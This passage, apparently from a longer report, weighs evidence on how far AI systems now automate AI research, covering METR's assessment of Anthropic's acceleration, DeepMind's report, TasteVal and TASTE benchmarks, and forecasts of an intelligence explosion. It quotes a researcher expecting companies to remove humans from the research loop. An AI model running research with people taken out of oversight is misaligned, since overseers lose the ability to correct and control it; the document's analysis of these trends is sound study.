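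Centaur's match with human brain activity is better evidence than its predictions of human choices, because it concerns internal states. It is still indirect, since the internal states of two systems that process the same information about a task will correlate to some extent even if they process it differently. Centaur may still be useful to psychologists. Binz and colleagues used it to find regularities in human choices that an existing theory had missed.

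Researchers have found one machine that does a human task differently from how it describes doing it, and another that predicts human choices without having human limits. In both cases, the machine performed like a human but worked differently. This doesn't show that the same is true of everything machines do well, and nobody has traced how a machine does a long piece of research in enough detail to tell.

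### Whether learning from people is a kind of copying

Nearly all of these systems learned from human writing, so one might object that their success is a kind of replication. On this view, they absorbed human ways of thinking from billions of pages, and their success shows only that human methods still work when a computer uses them.

Systems that use little or no human data offer a test of whether machines can match humans by other means. AlphaZero is the best-known example, though board games have fixed rules and a clear winner. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, which attempts unfamiliar puzzles by training a new network on each puzzle alone. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle and uses that to fill in the missing part. It solves about 20–34% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, but only about 4% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

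In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It breeds and selects small programs that compress a puzzle, and it scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30 seconds of computing on each. It learns nothing from human text, but its designers put human knowledge into it another way, by hand-building detectors for basic patterns. Faisal also mentions a small model, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69%.

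By comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top competition score of 24% for 2025, and the winning entry in 2026 scored 91.25%. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that machines can solve some unfamiliar problems without learning from human writing, though such systems are so far well behind the best. People also made the puzzles, for people to solve.

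The objection is therefore right that human writing has been extremely useful, but it is less convincing as a claim about how the networks work. Writing is a product of thought, and someone who learns chess from Kasparov's books doesn't come to think with the same mental processes as Kasparov. Training adjusts a network until it predicts the text well, whatever internal process it uses. For addition, this process turned out to differ from the textbook method. For other tasks, the evidence doesn't rule out that a network may learn to reproduce the processes behind a text because that is the best way to predict it.

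A version of the objection that is more worrying for the forecast is that machines trained on human work can only recombine it. Claude's counterexample built on an earlier construction, but no text contained the answer to the invariant subspace problem, and two prominent attempts by experts had pointed to the opposite answer. Human mathematicians also build on one another's constructions, so if Claude's work is recombination, it is hard to say what a person does that isn't. The organisers of ARC-AGI plan to look for a difference. According to Faisal, they aim to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones.

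If machines do need human writing to get started, an intelligence explosion by this route would depend on human minds as the source of that writing. This doesn't mean the machines have to think as the writers did. The dependence may also weaken, since Genewein and colleagues expect that machines could keep learning from data they generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world, if high-quality data run out.

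### Why this evidence leaves consciousness open

Even if Lindsey and colleagues had found that the model adds the way schoolchildren do, including carrying, this wouldn't have shown that it was conscious of adding. The calculator that Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s carried tens with a falling lever, and hardly anyone thinks it experienced anything. An unfamiliar method doesn't show that experience is missing either, because a conscious being might also use one.

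Drawing a conclusion about consciousness from a mechanism requires a theory of which mechanisms matter. Functionalists would look at how information moves through the system and what it does there, so better tracing might one day give them an answer they accept. Seth, Block and Tononi would still object that a computer might have the right organisation but be made of the wrong material. Better machine performance at mathematics or housework won't settle that disagreement.

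## Evidence on which human abilities AI research still needs

Determining what a machine contributes to AI research is easier than determining whether it is conscious. AI companies already use their models to build the next ones, so researchers can examine each part of the work to see what people still do. But much of the evidence is confidential, and the parts of the work that seem hardest to automate are also the hardest to measure.

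### Dividing up the work

In *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own experience, Anthropic says building a leading model takes engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next. Someone also has to hire people and decide which projects get the computers.

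AI researchers often call good judgement about research "taste". *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, separates strategic taste from tactical taste. Strategic taste includes choosing a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves investigation. Tactical taste includes designing an experiment that distinguishes between two hypotheses and interpreting the results. A researcher with only tactical taste might spend years running well-designed experiments on an unimportant question.

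### Writing code and running experiments

People have handed most of the coding to AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

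Completing a whole research project is harder for AI agents than writing code. In spring 2026, the research institute Ai2 (2026) gave agents research ideas and asked them to produce working code and a written report. The best agent often completed 60–70% of the steps, but it finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. The two figures are compatible because an agent with a 70% chance of success at each of ten independent steps would complete all ten only 2.8% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete all ten 60% of the time, so this gain in reliability could remove most of the need for a person to step in.

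According to Chan and colleagues, newer models such as GPT-6 still fail some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But at Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, with people more closely involved in the rest.

### Choosing experiments and judging results

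In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research judgement separately from coding. They recruited 24 experts and set eight open-ended AI research tasks. The experts and AI models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best expert attempt on each task.

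Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models would have matched the best expert attempts only about four months before reaching Opus 5.5's score. This is strong evidence against the idea that only people can design experiments well. It is weaker evidence about strategic taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks.

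Earlier in 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, implement and test these insights. But the model was poor at judging the quality of ideas, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions.

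Anthropic tests that kind of recognition with TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation). It contains 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that they preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the official answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort setting, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

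However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, whereas TasteVal measures results. A model that disagreed with the experts might be wrong, or it might be right about something they missed. The experts' ratings are also an unreliable standard. They initially agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, and agreement improved after the experts discussed the proposals and Anthropic kept only the ratings they were confident about. Such low initial agreement makes it hard to say how much of the experts' taste is a real ability that machines lack.

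There is much less evidence about management. Claude has coordinated dozens of subagents on a mathematics problem, but it didn't have to hire them or resolve conflicts between them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's recent speed-up. Lambert expects companies to keep people in charge of allocating computers. Their reason would be control rather than ability, so they might do this even if a machine would decide better, which could slow research.

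### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these tests measures how much faster AI research goes as a whole. METR staff spent eleven weeks trying to estimate this for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

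Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks in one score. The estimates vary considerably:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
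| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

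METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

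According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI, the researcher said, staff now test many more ideas. In this example, AI does the implementation and people still choose what to try. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". So if METR is right, progress roughly doubled while people were still supplying abilities that AI lacked.

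Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence of where human abilities still limit the work. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

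METR accepted no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had its own interest in the assessment because investors might welcome news of rapid progress.

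But Anthropic also had a reason to play down the acceleration, since its own safety policy sets thresholds for it. In a public document in August, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using a private version of that document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

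### Why faster researchers need not mean equally fast progress

In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, yet the company's models improve only twice as fast. The gap may exist because people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of how much more valuable the work was ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

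Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a very large speed-up for researchers is consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. A model's capabilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms improve faster than before, they must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
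2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. With the same computing power, doubling progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour required keeps rising. By October it may have been about ten times as much as without AI.

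Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. It is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but that number came from an emoji vote in a company chat, which is a weak check.

Tadepalli, whose growth model separated efficiency from capability, gives the computers more of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

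software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by only 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computers for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR is confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but Tadepalli is referring to the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, so the two claims are compatible. One might still call AI the ultimate cause if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made them more useful.

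Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes instead that if extra labour doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power, the strongest claims some economists have made about such a bottleneck are false. Davidson allows that computing power could still hold research back later, and that some better algorithms may work only in larger models than companies can yet afford to train. Tadepalli's argument weakens Davidson's conclusion, because if computing power for experiments grew along with labour, nobody has yet seen what happens when labour grows alone.

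### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Other companies may not have seen the same acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

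People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the code changes. If those changes took as long as they did before AI, even doing the other 12% instantly would speed up the coding by only 14%. But a change that would once have taken a day counts towards the 88% even if someone now spends only five minutes steering it, so the figure is a poor measure of how much human time the work still needs. For the same reason, it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26% for work that AI completed under high-level supervision.

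The two companies' results suggest that automating most coding isn't enough to speed up progress, as Narayanan argued from the software industry's experience. The companies may differ in how well their models handle the rest of the work, or Anthropic may have bought more computers for experiments. They also measure progress differently.

On 29 November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This and the October report could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. If ideas get harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep up its usual pace. AI could then be responsible for much of the progress without making it faster. The situation may also have changed since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have described it more favourably than the report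 did.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers about automating their own field. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. The team invited 182 people, found partly by searching for authors who had written about recursive self-improvement, so the participants probably took the subject more seriously than most of their colleagues.

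Seventeen participants expected automation to proceed in roughly the same order. AI would first speed up coding, while people still had to oversee everything. It would then carry out parts of a project itself under high-level human direction. Finally, it would run the whole research cycle. One participant thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at machine learning research. Another predicted that in the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

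This order implies that the participants thought direction and oversight would be harder to automate than writing code. A few instead described progress by the length of the projects AI could handle, from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. On that view, the hard part is keeping a long project on track, which may use many abilities at once.

The participants agreed less about what would happen after full automation. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers knew more about their own systems but also had more reason to believe in them. Experts at a workshop on the same subject were also divided. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as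 a mundane extension of existing tools.

### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

Patel forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. In defending this forecast, he quotes Ord's remark that there is very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel doesn't dispute this, but answers that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without that ability.

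He then argues that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept such as a group may be worth more to them than answers to a long list of questions. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. A friend of his who works in AI thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. Patel concludes that persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields can achieve a lot in AI research.

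The example is persuasive about the kind of work that went into the transformer, but it is easy to say afterwards which existing ideas to combine. In 2015 there were many other promising combinations, and somebody had to decide which were worth testing. Choosing well is much more valuable when each experiment takes weeks on expensive computers than when experiments are quick and cheap enough for a machine to try them all.

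The computer scientist Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. In his 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argued that research effort and computing power complement each other, so a huge number of automated researchers would soon run short of computers for their experiments. He also thought that AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted.

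The disagreement is therefore partly about a human ability and partly about a resource. Patel thinks AI research can do without deep questions, while Erdil doubts that it can advance without much more computing power. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on the need for computing power. According to the limited data they cite, software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Nobody knows whether experiments do need this increase. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but other results may hold only at a small scale.

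TasteVal is relevant to this disagreement because a researcher who learns more from each experiment needs fewer computers. If the models' efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would increase 16-fold in a year, which would ease the shortage Erdil expects. But efficiency can't rise forever, since some questions require at least one large experiment. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, however well it is designed.

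### Telling a lasting bottleneck from a temporary one

AI systems that do research might remain bad at choosing problems while they improve at everything else. To find out how much this matters, a company could give two teams the same computers and the same broad goal. Experienced people would choose the problems for one team and machines would do the rest, while machines would do everything on the other team. The company could repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

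The missing ability would be a temporary bottleneck if the machines' disadvantage shrank each time. It would also be temporary if the machines never learned to choose as well as people but made up for it by running more experiments. In that case, AI research wouldn't need the human ability.

If the bottleneck were lasting, the machines' disadvantage would stay the same or grow over several generations, even as their coding improved and experiments became cheaper. The pace of progress would then depend mostly on how many good human researchers a company had. Under Tadepalli's growth model, this would mean that the human share of the work had stopped shrinking, and more copies of the same AI wouldn't help for long.

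The evidence so far suggests that tactical taste is a temporary bottleneck. An earlier Claude model got two of METR's five insights and a later one got four, and later models overtook the experts on TasteVal. There is no comparable record for strategic taste, partly because feedback is slow. If it takes two years to find out whether a line of research was worth starting, even a long career provides only a few dozen lessons, and a machine that needed thousands might have trouble learning from experience.

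Machines could learn from history how to choose research problems. Researchers could train a model only on work published before 2015, ask it which ideas deserved more research, and check whether its answers included the attention mechanism or other ideas that later succeeded. If such models regularly did better than the experts of the time, it would be much harder to believe that choosing problems requires a human. Repeated failure would be less conclusive, because the model might lack information or need better training.

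Such tests will need frequent replacement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models can do nearly everything on a test, a stalled score may mean only that the test has become too easy.

Researchers must also rule out a shortage of computers, which can look like a missing ability. Machines with human-level judgement might make no faster progress than people if they had to wait for experiments to finish. To tell the difference, a company could give some teams more computers and others better human researchers. If only the extra computers helped, replicating more human abilities wouldn't speed up the research either.
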